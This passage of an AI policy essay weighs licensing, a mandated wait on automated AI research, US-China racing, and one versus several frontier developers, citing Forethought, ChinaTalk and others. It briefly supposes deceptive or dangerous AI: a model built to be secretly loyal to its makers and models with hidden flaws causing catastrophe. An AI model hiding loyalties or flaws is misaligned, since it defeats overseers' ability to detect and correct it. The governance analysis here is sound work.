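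AI safety critics object that Amodei's wait is too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock doubts Anthropic's sincerity because the only federal bill it has supported included no such measures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to become severely dangerous. Governments would then give developers that passed it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI.

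A country that imposed a wait on its own would worry about rivals catching up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American developers' work. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, Lifland's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up at least half of the current American lead. But they would probably slow down somewhat, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

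American officials might still think their country's lead is too small to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. An international license that imposed the same wait on American and Chinese developers would make that question less important.

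### Several developers or one

Governments could end the race between licensees by allowing only one developer. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single Western project would probably be worse than several, although it considers the question very uncertain. Its main concern is that a single project would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise and motive to expose abuses, such as a model built to be secretly loyal to its makers. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, whereas a monopoly could keep its best model for itself.

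A well-designed monopoly could have some of the same checks. For example, it could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to pay for political lobbying. Forethought replies that these checks would be a matter of policy, so the people in charge of the project could abandon them once they had enough power, but would find it harder to get rid of competitors.

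Several developers can also try different methods and copy whichever works best. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have this influence, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the influence isn't worth the faster race, because he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. A license could require developers to adopt good practices whether or not the company that invented them was ahead.

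The argument that several developers avoid a single point of failure holds only if a sound model can contain the damage from a flawed one. If a single flawed model can cause a catastrophe by itself, three developers are more dangerous than one. Suppose each developer's model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that all three models are flawed is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 27%. Adding licensees also makes it more likely that at least one breaks the rules. If each licensee independently has a 95% chance of obeying them, the chance that all of them obey is 86% with three licensees and 60% with ten.

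Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a project of several countries, led by the United States. Its members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would give it at least a short-term monopoly. With no close rivals, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage, and Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months each would help a great deal. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

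The two Forethought papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the 2024 paper is about a Western project closely tied to the US government, while the 2026 paper proposes dividing control among countries so that none dominates. The 2026 paper still lists concentration of power, bureaucracy and reduced innovation as possible drawbacks of its approach compared with regulated private companies.

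The earlier paper also gives reasons to think a single project would reduce racing less than its supporters hope. Teams inside the project could compete with one another, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Above all, a single Western project might prompt China to combine its own developers, speed up and try harder to steal the project's models. The 2026 proposal would invite China to join but not as a founding member, so a race with China could continue. A licensing regime that included Chinese developers would leave more competitors but might restrain the race with China, which is the more dangerous one.

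Governments could also combine licensing with a joint project. Licensed companies would keep competing to build products, but only the joint project could use the newest models to automate AI research. Companies would keep some independence, and no licensee could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one by having its models build their successors. This would work only if inspectors could tell product development from AI research, and if the companies trusted the joint project not to compete with them.
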